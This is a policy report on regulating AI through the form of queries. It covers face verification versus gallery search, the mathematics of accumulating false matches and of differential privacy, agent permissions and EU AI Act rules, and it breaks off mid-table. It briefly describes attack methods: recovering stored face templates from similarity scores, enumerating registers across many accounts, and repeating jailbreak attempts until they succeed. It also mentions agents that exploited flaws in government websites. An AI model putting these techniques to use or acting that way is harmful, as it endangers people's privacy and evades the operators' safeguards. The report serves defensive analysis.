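# Regulating AI by how it is queried: one-to-one checks, one-to-many searches and limits on agents

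## What it means to regulate the query rather than the model

Regulating AI by how it is queried means attaching legal duties or access limits to the form of a request rather than to the model that answers it. Face recognition is the clearest example. The same software can confirm that a traveller matches her passport photograph or search a whole city's stored faces to identify a stranger, and a lawmaker may want to allow the check but restrict the search. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now raise a similar issue. The same model can answer a single question or run for hours as an agent, repeatedly choosing its next step and carrying it out with tools such as a web browser.

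Regulating the query means setting rules for the form of a request to an AI system, or query structure. This covers how many records a request touches, what it returns, how often a user may ask, and whether the system may chain steps together or take actions. Most proposals for AI law have other targets. Some regulate the model, usually once its training has used more than a set amount of computation. Others regulate particular uses, such as hiring or lending, or the companies that build the largest models.

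### One face model, two services

*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a neural network for matching faces. It takes a cropped photograph of a face and returns 128 numbers, called an embedding, that act as the coordinates of a point in space. The network was trained on 100 to 200 million pictures of about 8 million people. Each training example had two pictures of one person and one of somebody else, and the network was adjusted to place the two matching pictures close together and the third farther away by at least a fixed margin. This procedure is not specific to phones, border control or policing.

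Any two embeddings a and b then have a distance:

d(a, b) = (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₂₈ − b₁₂₈)²

Every embedding has length 1, so the distance runs from 0, for identical embeddings, to 4, for points on opposite sides of a sphere. A shorter distance means a higher similarity, and the system declares a match when the similarity is above a threshold chosen by the operator. For one set of example photographs with varied light and pose, a distance threshold of 1.1 classified every pair correctly. A stricter threshold lets in fewer strangers but turns away more rightful owners.

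Suppose a phone maker and a police force both license this model. The phone uses it for one-to-one (1:1) verification. It stores one embedding of its owner, and at each attempt to unlock it, the model turns the camera image into a new embedding. The software computes the distance between the two, compares it with the cutoff and returns yes or no. The police use the model for one-to-many (1:N) identification, with a gallery of N stored embeddings that have names attached. The model turns a still from a security camera into an embedding in the same way, but the software computes its distance from each of the N embeddings and returns the nearest few.

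Schroff and colleagues treat verification and recognition as routine operations once the embeddings have been computed. Verification checks the distance between two embeddings against a threshold, and recognition looks for the nearest neighbours. *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) defines them as two functions. Recognition takes one image and returns an identity, while verification takes two images and returns 1 or 0, typically by comparing embeddings from a recognition model.

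The phone could also store the data for a large search. FaceNet needs 128 bytes per face, so a gallery of ten million people would take up about 1.3 gigabytes. FaceNet's accuracy of 99.63 percent on a standard test set called Labeled Faces in the Wild was measured by judging pairs of faces, which is the phone's task. That figure does not carry over to the police search, where each request makes N comparisons and so has N chances of error.

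### The parts of a query

The number of records a query searches matters most to people who never asked to be checked. A 1:1 check concerns someone who claims an identity, while a 1:N search covers everyone in the gallery, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with the case. This is roughly why Recital 17 of the EU AI Act excludes verification from the definition of remote biometric identification.

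A system can return a yes or no, a similarity score, or a ranked list. A score shows how close a failed match came to succeeding. A ranked list provides the names of possible matches. Unless the operator also applies a threshold, the list always includes the nearest faces in the gallery, even when the person in the picture is not among them.

Without a cap on the number of requests, the distinction between a check and a search disappears, because anyone who can run unlimited 1:1 checks against records of their choosing can perform a 1:N search by checking all N records in turn. A law that permits verification checks without limiting their number therefore permits slow identification, unless it also requires the person being checked to be present.

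Queries also differ in what happens after the system answers. A successful one-to-one check unlocks a phone. The result of a one-to-many search may go to an officer who weighs it, or it may control a locked gate or start a further search in another database without human review.

Rules about the form of a query differ from rules about who may ask and for what purpose, though the two usually appear together. "Only detectives may search the gallery" and "only for violent crime" don't change the search itself. As a rough test, a rule concerns form if software could enforce it from the content and number of requests, without knowing who sent them or why. Software can count records or withhold a ranked list, but it can't detect that a detective is lying about the case.

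The Clearview AI settlement combines limits on who may search a face database with a limit on what the searches return. Clearview built the database by scraping billions of images from platforms such as Facebook (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and five other groups sued it under an Illinois biometric privacy law, and the court signed the consent order on 11 May 2022, according to the ACLU. Under the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, Clearview may not give most private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States access to its database of face embeddings, and may not serve Illinois state and local agencies for five years. Illinois residents can also submit a photograph, and Clearview must then try to block search results that include them.

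No term restricts the algorithm. Federal agencies and police in other states may keep running the full search, and a separate clause rules out any further limit on Clearview's contracts. In a statement carried by Biometric Update, Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said the company intended to offer the same algorithm to commercial customers "without the database, in a consent based manner". He cited unlocking a phone as an existing use of face recognition.

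When rules limit both the type of query and who may make it, it is hard to tell how much each limit reduces misuse. If a country limits an identity service to one-to-one checks by licensed firms and misuse stays low, the licensing requirement may have contributed as much as the limit on queries.

### From galleries to agents

One user of a language model might ask it how to dispute a charge on a bank statement, then read the answer. Another might give the same model a browser, the login for their bank account and an instruction to get the money back, with no limit on the number of steps.

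| Part of the query | Phone unlock | Police gallery search | One question to a chatbot | Agent with browser and login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records touched | One stored face | All N in the gallery | The user's message | Any page or account within reach |
| What comes back | Yes or no | Ranked list of candidates | Text | Text and completed actions |
| Requests allowed | A few attempts | As many as policy permits | One | No cap |
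| Chaining and action | Opens the phone | An officer decides what follows | None | The model picks and takes each next step |

Several works on AI risk also observe that a model's risk depends on how it is deployed. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists variables that a developer can adjust at deployment, including whether the system executes tasks or only responds to queries, how long its chains of action may be, and how deep the user's access goes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that identical models can have different risk profiles when one sits in an isolated test environment and another can invoke tools. Restricting access may therefore reduce the consequences of a failure without changing the model. The same passage cautions that a model limited to a text box still has indirect influence whenever people act on its advice.

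Controls on agents can be more specific than which tools they may use. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes affordances, the resources a system can use to affect the world, from permissions, which limit how it can use each one. In the bank example, the browser is an affordance, and read-only access to the account would be a permission. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) groups agents by the actions they can take, such as running code or modifying documents, because many different tools allow the same action. Under this approach, systems that can do more get stricter controls, and low-risk systems get lighter ones.

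The analogy with faces is imperfect in two ways. A gallery has a countable N, while an agent on the open web interacts with an indefinite number of things that differ greatly in importance. Tools and extra computation also make a language model more capable, whereas a larger gallery does not make a face model better at comparing faces. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, cite Big Sleep, a Google system that joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Limiting how a language model is queried therefore partly limits its capability, so the picture of one fixed model under two sets of rules needs some qualification.

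No text seems to state a general principle that covers both gallery searches and agents. This report assembles one from biometric law, the literature on structured access that began with Toby Shevlane's proposal for controlled interfaces, and newer work on agents' permissions. Ansari (2026) comes closest in *Beyond Training*, asking what becomes possible once regulation shifts "from the training run to the inference call" (a single request to a finished model). Ansari lists twenty mechanisms, including rate limits and tool permissions, and finds that fifteen of them are supported by commercial technology already in production. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic's published rate limits ran from 50 requests a minute for its lowest tier of customers to 4,000 for its highest numbered tier.

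Other frameworks are closely related. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) separates what a system can do from the terms on which people may use it, but its scale of access runs from none to anonymous download, so it mainly measures how widely a system is available. Curl and Rozenshtein sort AI legislation by the harm it addresses, the factors that shape its design and the actor it targets, but they do not list the form of the request under any of the three.

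### Model, use and developer as rival targets

The best argument for regulating models is that danger starts with what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that many capabilities can be used for good or harm, and that capabilities, though an imperfect proxy for risk, are easier to evaluate than risk itself. A rule on the model also applies before anyone has sent a query, and to only a handful of companies. Existing rules mostly apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety plans from developers of models above 10²⁶.

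That trigger is weakening. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment), point to OpenAI's o1 models, which perform better when given more time to compute an answer. The small version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and almost certainly fell below the Californian threshold. Goemans and colleagues report that a downloadable model with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, when they used a technique that combines many attempts at an answer. Testing capabilities directly is also difficult. According to an article in Fortune (2026), tests before release would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and context, including tools that do not exist yet.

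Defenders of model rules can reply that the striking demonstrations, including Big Sleep, ran on models at or near the frontier, so the base model is still the main place to intervene. Goemans and colleagues accept this, but want rules on systems, companies, agents and cloud providers to complement rules on models, because cheap improvements after training let more people reach a dangerous capability, even when they don't raise the maximum capability.

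Advocates of regulating use focus on where harm happens. In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) argue that hard guarantees from the technology are practically impossible, citing Anthropic's disclosure that some of its agents had exploited flaws in government websites. They would put guardrails on uses and consequences. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that risks in the industries that apply AI matter as much as those of frontier models, and that developers cannot manage them alone. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that regulators took this approach for years before ChatGPT, applying sector rules to predictive systems in credit, housing and employment.

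John deVadoss, who argues for regulating use in IEEE Spectrum, also objects to rules on models on free-speech grounds. American law has not settled whether that objection holds. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are speech, but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime.

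Ball and Ramakrishnan make two objections to rules on how AI is used. The first is that some of the risks that worry them most, such as a tendency to deceive, arise during training, and the user can't detect or fix them and may be the one harmed. The second is that use rules cover too much. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments wherever AI materially affected access to jobs or services, and they argue that its wording could have covered an employer who only posted a vacancy on social media. Their example is a small business, which they say the bill exempted as a user, but the point holds for larger employers.

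They propose regulating the developer instead. A company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research would be regulated, whatever its models are like. They think AI developers resemble banks more than drug makers, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight, while a drug seldom becomes riskier because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory. Regular disclosure by the company would spare regulators from defining what counts as a new model. It would also cover dangers that a model threshold would miss, such as a stolen algorithm or a saboteur on the staff.

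A spending threshold is vulnerable to proliferation. If systems well behind the frontier become dangerous, the threshold misses their makers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this. They also exclude narrow systems at the outset, naming facial recognition as an example, so their case against regulating use does not apply to gallery searches.

Like use rules, rules on query structure take effect after training, and they share part of the same weakness. A cap on steps does not remove a model's tendency to deceive, but it does limit the damage, since a model with that tendency can do less through a text box than with a bank login. Query rules largely avoid the Texas problem, because counting records or steps does not require deciding which purposes are consequential. However, they are blunt, since the same cap stops both an auditor's agent and a thief's.

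Rules on queries also need somebody at the interface who is willing to enforce them. Ansari's favourable ratings hold only if the operator cooperates and the user has low to medium skill. None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Retraining can remove controls inside a model, though those on the surrounding platform can survive. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer has no interface at which to count queries.

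## What mathematics predicts when queries multiply

When a model sits behind an interface, its operator can count requests. The count matters because the number of wrong answers and the amount a user can learn about the people in the records both grow with it. Probability theory gives the rate of growth in both cases.

### From one comparison to N

Let f be a system's false match rate, the chance that it wrongly matches two different people. Suppose a search compares a stranger's face with N stored faces, none of which is his. Each comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, so that the result of one carries no information about the others, the search avoids all N false matches with probability (1 − f)^N. The false positive identification rate (FPIR), the chance that the search returns at least one wrong match, is what remains:

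FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N

When N × f is far below 1, the chance of at least one false match is close to N × f. Daugman concludes in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification* that a search system needs to be roughly N times better than a checking system to have similar odds of avoiding a false match. In his example, a verifier that wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000 makes at least one false match in 86 percent of searches through 2,000 records.

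Phones do much better than that. Apple's and Google's systems typically report false match rates of about one in a million, according to Durbet, Grollemund and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security*. At that rate the formula gives:

| Gallery size N | Average false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
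| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A search of a million records produces one false match on average. Some searches produce several and 37 percent produce none, so the chance of at least one false match is 63 percent.

An operator can also work backwards from an acceptable error rate to the f it needs. With a million people enrolled, keeping false positives to one search in a hundred requires an f of about one in 100 million. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), put the usual target for f in one-to-one access control between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000.

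The same arithmetic makes a search easier to fool for an impostor who is willing to pass as anyone. Durbet and colleagues derive a median of about 0.69 / (N × f) tries before a search accepts a stranger. If a gate searched 10,000 enrolled faces at f = one in a million, there would be an even chance that it let a stranger in after about 69 had tried. If each stranger first had to claim an identity, the figure would be N times higher, about 690,000.

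### Where real searches depart from the formula

Faces in a gallery are not independent draws, because galleries contain siblings and twins, and a face that resembles one member of a family probably resembles another. Durbet and colleagues show that, whatever the dependence, the FPIR is at least f and at most N × f. The upper bound holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. N × f is a safe ceiling provided that f describes the people being compared.

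That condition often fails, because false match rates differ between groups. Suppose a system wrongly matches two women, or two men, once in a million comparisons, and a woman with a man once in ten million. One-to-one checks then have the same false match rates for women and men. But if a gallery holds 9,000 women and 1,000 men, a woman who is not enrolled has a 0.91 percent chance of a false match, while a man who is not enrolled has a 0.19 percent chance. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021) call this the watchlist imbalance effect in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*. They tested it with an open-source face recognition system and about 13,000 people. Their version of the formula somewhat overestimated the error rates but closely predicted the gaps between women and men.

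A model certified as fair in one-to-one checks may still be unfair in searches, because the fairness of a search also depends on the contents of the gallery, which the model's developer may never see.

Some software also changes how the error rate depends on N. Most search algorithms make N separate comparisons and sort the scores, but a "significant minority" do not, according to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. Some of these adjust the high end of the scores so that the FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. Others divide up the gallery to avoid most of the comparisons, which saves time but doesn't necessarily reduce errors, since the algorithm still looks for the most similar faces. The operator has to measure the FPIR of such systems by running searches.

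Even when the number of false matches is controlled, larger galleries produce more convincing ones, which makes a human reviewer's task harder. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews evidence that the best wrong match scores higher as the gallery grows, while the scores of true matches barely change.

Operators usually respond by making the criterion for a match stricter. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* argues that any biometric system must be stricter in one-to-many searches than in one-to-one checks. For iris recognition, the adjustment can be small. Lowering the maximum distance allowed between two matching iris codes from 0.33 to 0.29 reduces the odds of a false match from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 13 billion. The source attributes this to the statistics of iris codes and warns that other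 biometrics lack the same advantage.

A stricter threshold also rejects more true matches. NIST's results for one iris matcher, updated in May 2026, come from searches against 500,000 enrolled people. When searches used one eye, cutting the FPIR from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raised the share of enrolled people the system missed from 1.2 percent to 11.3 percent. With both eyes, that share rose only from 0.5 percent to 0.6 percent. The increase in misses therefore depends on how much identifying detail the sample contains, and a still from a street camera may contain little.

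### A watchlist on a street

Even with a low error rate, most alerts can be wrong if the base rate, the share of people scanned who are on the list, is very low.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives realistic rates for a British police system. With 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the system detected 89 percent of listed people who walked past and gave a false alert for about one in 5,700 of the others. Suppose 100,000 people pass the camera and ten of them are on the list. The system should raise about nine correct alerts and 18 false ones. About two out of three people flagged would be the wrong person, even though an unlisted passer-by is very unlikely to be flagged on any single walk past the camera.

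The laboratory also gives a rate of one false alert in 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800 faces. It calculated both rates from one test with a list of 180,000 faces, scaling the result down using the N × f rule. Only three test subjects set off false alerts at this threshold in that test, so the true rates could be noticeably higher or lower.

Cutting the list from 18,000 names to 1,800 reduces the expected false alerts in the example from 18 to about two. Whether each alert also becomes more reliable depends on which names are removed. If all ten wanted people stay on the list, more than four alerts in five are correct. If the police cut names at random, only one of the ten is likely to remain, and about two alerts in three are still wrong. A legal cap on the size of a watchlist therefore protects passers-by, but it makes alerts more reliable only if the police keep the names of the people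 most likely to turn up.

In one extreme case, a facial recognition pilot at London stations scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against such systems.

Searches can also multiply the number of patterns they look for. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks 1,000 facts about each person, such as places visited, where an innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching each suspicious pattern. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 patterns chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. Changing only the query, so that the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, raises the chance to about 1 in 4,400, which yields about 226 false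 alerts in a city of a million innocent people.

Pollanen assumes that people's matches are independent. Positive correlation between them would make at least one false alert less likely, not more likely as Pollanen says, because the errors would cluster and leave more occasions with none. The average would still be 226, so the practical warning still holds.

### Turning checks into a search

How long it takes to identify a stranger through one-to-one checks, by trying his photograph against every record, depends almost entirely on the cap on requests. For a register of 20 million people:

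- At 1,000 requests a day, trying every record takes 20,000 days, or about 55 years.
- At 1,000 requests a second, it takes 20,000 seconds, or under six hours.

A statute may define both services as verification because each request checks one record. In practice, the second works as a search engine with a short delay. The legal category is accurate only if the service has a query budget, meaning a cap on how many queries each user may make.

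The budget requires identified users, because somebody who can open 1,000 accounts, each with 1,000 requests a day, can search the whole register in 20 days. The operator also has to count requests by sender. Many services lock a record after several failed attempts, which protects that record against repeated guessing, but a search by enumeration needs only one attempt per record and never triggers the lock. Durbet and colleagues compare this to password spraying, in which an attacker tries one common password on many accounts.

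Two details make enumeration harder. First, the user has to supply an identity to check. If the register uses random 12-digit numbers and only 20 million are in use, one guess in 50,000 is a number in use, and trying them all would take about 32 years even at 1,000 requests a second. This protection disappears once a list of valid numbers leaks. Second, false matches accumulate as they do in an ordinary search. At f = one in a million, 20 million checks produce about 20 wrong matches besides the right one, leaving a shortlist of around 21 people that a known age or home town might reduce to one.

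What the service returns matters as well. In FaceNet, where every embedding has length 1, the distance between a submitted embedding a and a stored embedding b simplifies to:

d(a, b) = 2 − 2(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₁₂₈b₁₂₈)

If the service accepts embeddings directly and reveals the exact, unrounded distance, each reply gives an attacker one linear equation in the 128 unknown values of b. With 128 suitably chosen submissions, the attacker can solve for the stored face. Accepting only photographs makes the attack harder, but each score still shows whether the latest photograph came closer than the one before.

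A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit of information. A face stored in 128 bytes contains 1,024 bits, so in general an attacker needs at least about 1,024 such replies to recover it. The real number is usually far higher because almost every reply is a no. When only one stranger in a million matches, a no carries little more than a millionth of a bit. Durbet and colleagues treat the yes-or-no reply as the one that leaks the least. They also describe an earlier attack by Pagnin and colleagues that gradually locates a stored template using only yes-or-no replies, so withholding similarity scores slows an attacker down but doesn't replace a cap on queries.

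### Subtraction, noise and a privacy budget

Statisticians dealt with a similar problem long before face recognition. A census office or hospital wants to answer questions about groups without revealing anything about individuals. An obvious rule is to refuse any question about a small group.

Subtraction defeats that rule. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients and answers only questions that cover at least ten of them. An attacker knows that exactly one patient, a woman, was born in 1931, and asks two questions:

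- How many patients have diabetes? Answer: 37.
- How many patients born in any year except 1931 have diabetes? Answer: 36.

The two answers differ by one (37 − 36), so the woman has diabetes. The questions cover 100 and 99 people, and the clinic's rule allows both. If the clinic also refuses questions that leave out only a few patients, the attacker can ask about the 50 men, then about everyone who is male or born in 1931. Those two groups also differ by only one person. To stop this, the clinic would have to compare each question with every earlier one, including questions from other people who might be sharing answers.

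The clinic could add random errors to its counts instead. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out in 2003 how large the errors need to be. They modelled a database as a string of n digits, one for each person and each either 0 or 1, and let an attacker ask how many 1s there are in any chosen subset. Every answer may be wrong by up to E.

Their first result concerns an attacker who can ask about every possible subset. The attacker looks for any candidate database that fits all the answers to within E. The real database fits them too, so the two databases' counts for any subset differ by at most 2E. For the subset of people with a one in the candidate and a zero in the real database, the counts differ by the size of the subset, so it contains at most 2E people. The same limit applies to people with a zero in the candidate and a one in the real database, so the attacker gets at most 4E people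 wrong. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 50, the attacker recovers at least 9,800 records correctly.

Asking about every subset takes 2ⁿ questions, which is impossible for any sizeable database. More importantly, Dinur and Nissim showed that a feasible number is enough when the errors are smaller. As *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) summarises it, answering on the order of n log n random questions is not private if the error in each answer is well below √n. For a million people, √n is 1,000, so errors of a few dozen would look like ample protection to anyone who saw a single answer but would not stop an attacker who had enough of them.

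The theorem does not mean that an attacker can reconstruct every published table, because many different databases may be compatible with the same statistics, as *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out. But *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes a reconstruction attack on Diffix, a working query system, and finds that the attack's accuracy depends on the size of the data, the errors and the number of questions.

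Dinur and Nissim also showed that privacy is provable when errors grow with the square root of the number of answers, according to *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020). A database owner can therefore either add more noise as questions accumulate or keep the noise constant and limit the number of questions.

Differential privacy, which Nissim later developed with Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Adam Smith, turns the limit into a budget. It compares two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs:

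Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If δ is zero, one person's data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. For ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.1, so an observer learns very little about whether that person was included.

These losses add up over queries. Ten queries at ε = 0.1 have a total loss of at most ε = 1, which means one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of up to about 2.7. An owner who sets a budget of 1 can answer those ten queries and then has to stop. More refined accounting allows somewhat more queries within the same budget, but repeated queries still use it up.

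For *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) wanted statistics from confidential company audits to help them build realistic test tasks for AI agents. They set a limit on total privacy loss before opening the files, then added up the loss from all their measurements, including six financial ratios and sixteen features of the records. The total came to ε ≈ 3.65 with δ = 0.00001. Apart from the small allowance δ, adding or removing any one audit file could therefore change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 38, a fairly loose guarantee in the worst case. Further use of the released statistics added no privacy loss.

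Unlike the daily cap on an identity service, such a budget is set for the dataset and covers all users together, since they could pool their answers. It also doesn't reset each day. Differential privacy can't protect the answer to an identity check, because a useful reply has to depend heavily on one person's record. Operators of those services must rely on cruder controls on who asks and how often.

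### Repeated attempts by a language model

The first formula also describes a language model that tries the same task several times. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k tries pass@k. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) plots it for p = 0.04, where p is the chance of success on each try. At that rate, a model has an even chance of succeeding within 17 tries and a 98 percent chance within 100. The calculation is the same as for face search, except that the repeated event is now one the user wants. If the user is trying to get around a model's safeguards, success can harm the public. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such attacks often fail on a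 single attempt, but their success rate can climb to nearly 100 percent with repetition.

A provider could use the formula to set a query budget. If each attempt at an attack has a 1 percent chance of success and the provider wants to keep the overall chance below 10 percent, it can allow up to ten attempts. As with the identity register, this works only if the attacker can't come back under another name.

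Among other things, the independence assumption ignores differences between tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 8 percent of the time on half of a set of tasks and never on the other half. Its average is 4 percent, but after 100 tries it will solve about 50 percent of the tasks, not the 98 percent the simple formula predicts, and more tries won't help. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that when a set contains enough very hard tasks, the unsolved share shrinks as a power of the number of tries, much more slowly than the formula predicts. If that power is one half, for example, cutting the unsolved share by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many tries.

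Huang and colleagues' audit tasks show how far actual results can differ from those predicted by assuming independent attempts. Their best model passed 69 percent of single attempts. If every attempt independently had that chance of passing, the model would pass a given task at least once in eight tries 99.99 percent of the time, and pass all eight tries 5 percent of the time. The actual figures were 87 percent and 44 percent, because some tasks were reliably easy for the model and others reliably hard.

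Attempts at one task can also be related. A model may repeat the same mistake, so that 100 tries are equivalent to fewer than 100 independent ones. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) represents this with an "effective number" of independent trials. Dependence can also raise the chance of success. An agent that reads the error message from its first attempt may do better on its second, and an attacker can reword a request after each refusal. The formula then underestimates the chance of success, and a budget based on it allows too many attempts.

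Small tests make all of this harder to judge. A model with a 3 percent chance per try fails 20 times in a row more often than not, yet it succeeds within 100 tries 95 percent of the time. An evaluator who saw the 20 failures and entered p = 0 would predict that it never succeeds. More generally, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds that putting an estimated p into the formula gives biased results. The standard remedy is to run n attempts, count the c successes, and calculate how often a random selection of k attempts would include at least one of them:

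pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The method needs at least as many test runs as attempts, so 20 test runs can't directly show what a user might achieve in 10,000 attempts.

Finally, pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, whether or not the user can tell which one. A program can check a mathematical proof or test code. Medical advice and forecasts usually can't be checked this way, so 100 different answers may leave the user no better off than one. The police officer with a ranked list of faces has the same difficulty picking the right one, and neither formula measures how good that choice is.

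### Limits and rates

A legislator can therefore use mathematics to calculate how fast errors accumulate in a growing gallery, how long a request cap delays a determined user, and how much noise a given number of answers requires. Some results, such as the N × f ceiling and Dinur and Nissim's theorems, are limits that better engineering can't remove. Others depend on rates that someone has to measure on the relevant people or tasks.

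The mathematics doesn't cover how institutions behave. The 55-year figure holds only if nobody raises the cap of 1,000 requests a day, grants the police an exemption or shares a login. The watchlist example gives the share of alerts that are wrong, but not whether an officer will treat an alert as a reason to look twice or as grounds for arrest. Only the wording of the rules and the record of their use can show what happens in practice.

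## Legal texts that separate checking an identity from searching for one

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes checking an identity from searching for one in three definitions. Biometric verification is an automated one-to-one comparison of a person's biometric data with data provided earlier. Biometric identification establishes who somebody is by comparing their biometric data with that of individuals in a database. A remote biometric identification system identifies people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance", by comparison with a reference database.

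The third definition treats distance as typical but doesn't require it, so the definition depends on whether the person takes part. If someone knowingly stands in front of a system while it searches a database for them, the system isn't doing verification, because it compares them with more than one record, but it isn't doing remote identification either. Some one-to-many searches therefore fall outside the Act's strictest rules on identification, which apply only to the remote kind.

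Recital 17 is one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act without creating duties. According to the recital, the Act leaves out verification because such systems are likely to have only a minor impact on fundamental rights compared with systems that may process the data of many people who play no active part. The recital excludes systems that confirm a claimed identity. It also excludes systems that confirm identity solely to give access to a service, a device or secure premises, even if the person doesn't claim to be anyone in particular. For example, an office door that recognises any of 300 employees confirms identity for access, but it has to search 300 records to do so.

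The exclusion also depends on what a system is intended for. It shouldn't protect someone who uses repeated one-to-one checks to identify a stranger, but the definition doesn't set the limit on requests that would expose that person.

### The ban on live searches

Article 5(1)(h) prohibits using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. All of these elements must be present, so the ban does not cover a shop that scans its customers, unless it acts for the police, or a detective who searches last month's footage. The ban has applied since February 2025. It covers only use, so a company may still develop and sell the software.

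There are exceptions where a live search is strictly necessary for one of these aims:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of the crimes listed in Annex II, such as murder or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

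Police can rely on an exception only in a country that has passed a law allowing it. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, and a court or independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In an urgent case, they can start without authorisation and apply for it within 24 hours, but if the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data.

Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are targeting. This restricts the gallery, but the cameras still scan everyone who walks past. The Act also requires limits on time and place, which are the only protection against scanning too many passers-by.

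The law distinguishes live searches from later ones by timing. Recital 17 defines real time to include comparison without significant delay, and provides that minor delays must not become a way around the rules. It sets no limit in minutes or hours. The ban doesn't apply to a police force that searches yesterday's footage, even if it uses the same model and gallery as a live system and makes the same N comparisons per face. Recital 32 justifies the stricter treatment of live searches partly on the ground that their effects are immediate, which leaves little opportunity to check or correct a result.

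The Act usually classes searches outside the ban as high-risk, which means they are allowed but subject to duties such as risk management, record keeping and human oversight. Annex III, point 1(a), puts remote biometric identification in this category but expressly excludes verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

Under Article 14(5), at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Under Article 26(10), police who search recorded material for a particular suspect or convicted person need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, either in advance or within 48 hours. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence.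 That exemption appears to cover identifying an unknown face filmed at a crime scene, which is one of the most familiar uses of a police gallery.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, the AI Act restricts live police searches but doesn't impose its high-risk duties on searches of recordings.

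Article 5(1)(e) separately bans AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. Because the ban concerns the gallery itself, Clearview's database would be an obvious target, whatever kind of search its customers ran.

### Active participation and the number of records

The European Commission has published worked examples of how to classify biometric systems under Annex III. Such guidance, draft or final, doesn't bind the courts, but companies and regulators are likely to follow it. In several of the examples, similar searches fall into different categories.

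| Example | Records compared | Does the person take part? | High-risk as remote identification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer compares a driver's fingerprint with the one on their ID card | One | Yes | No |
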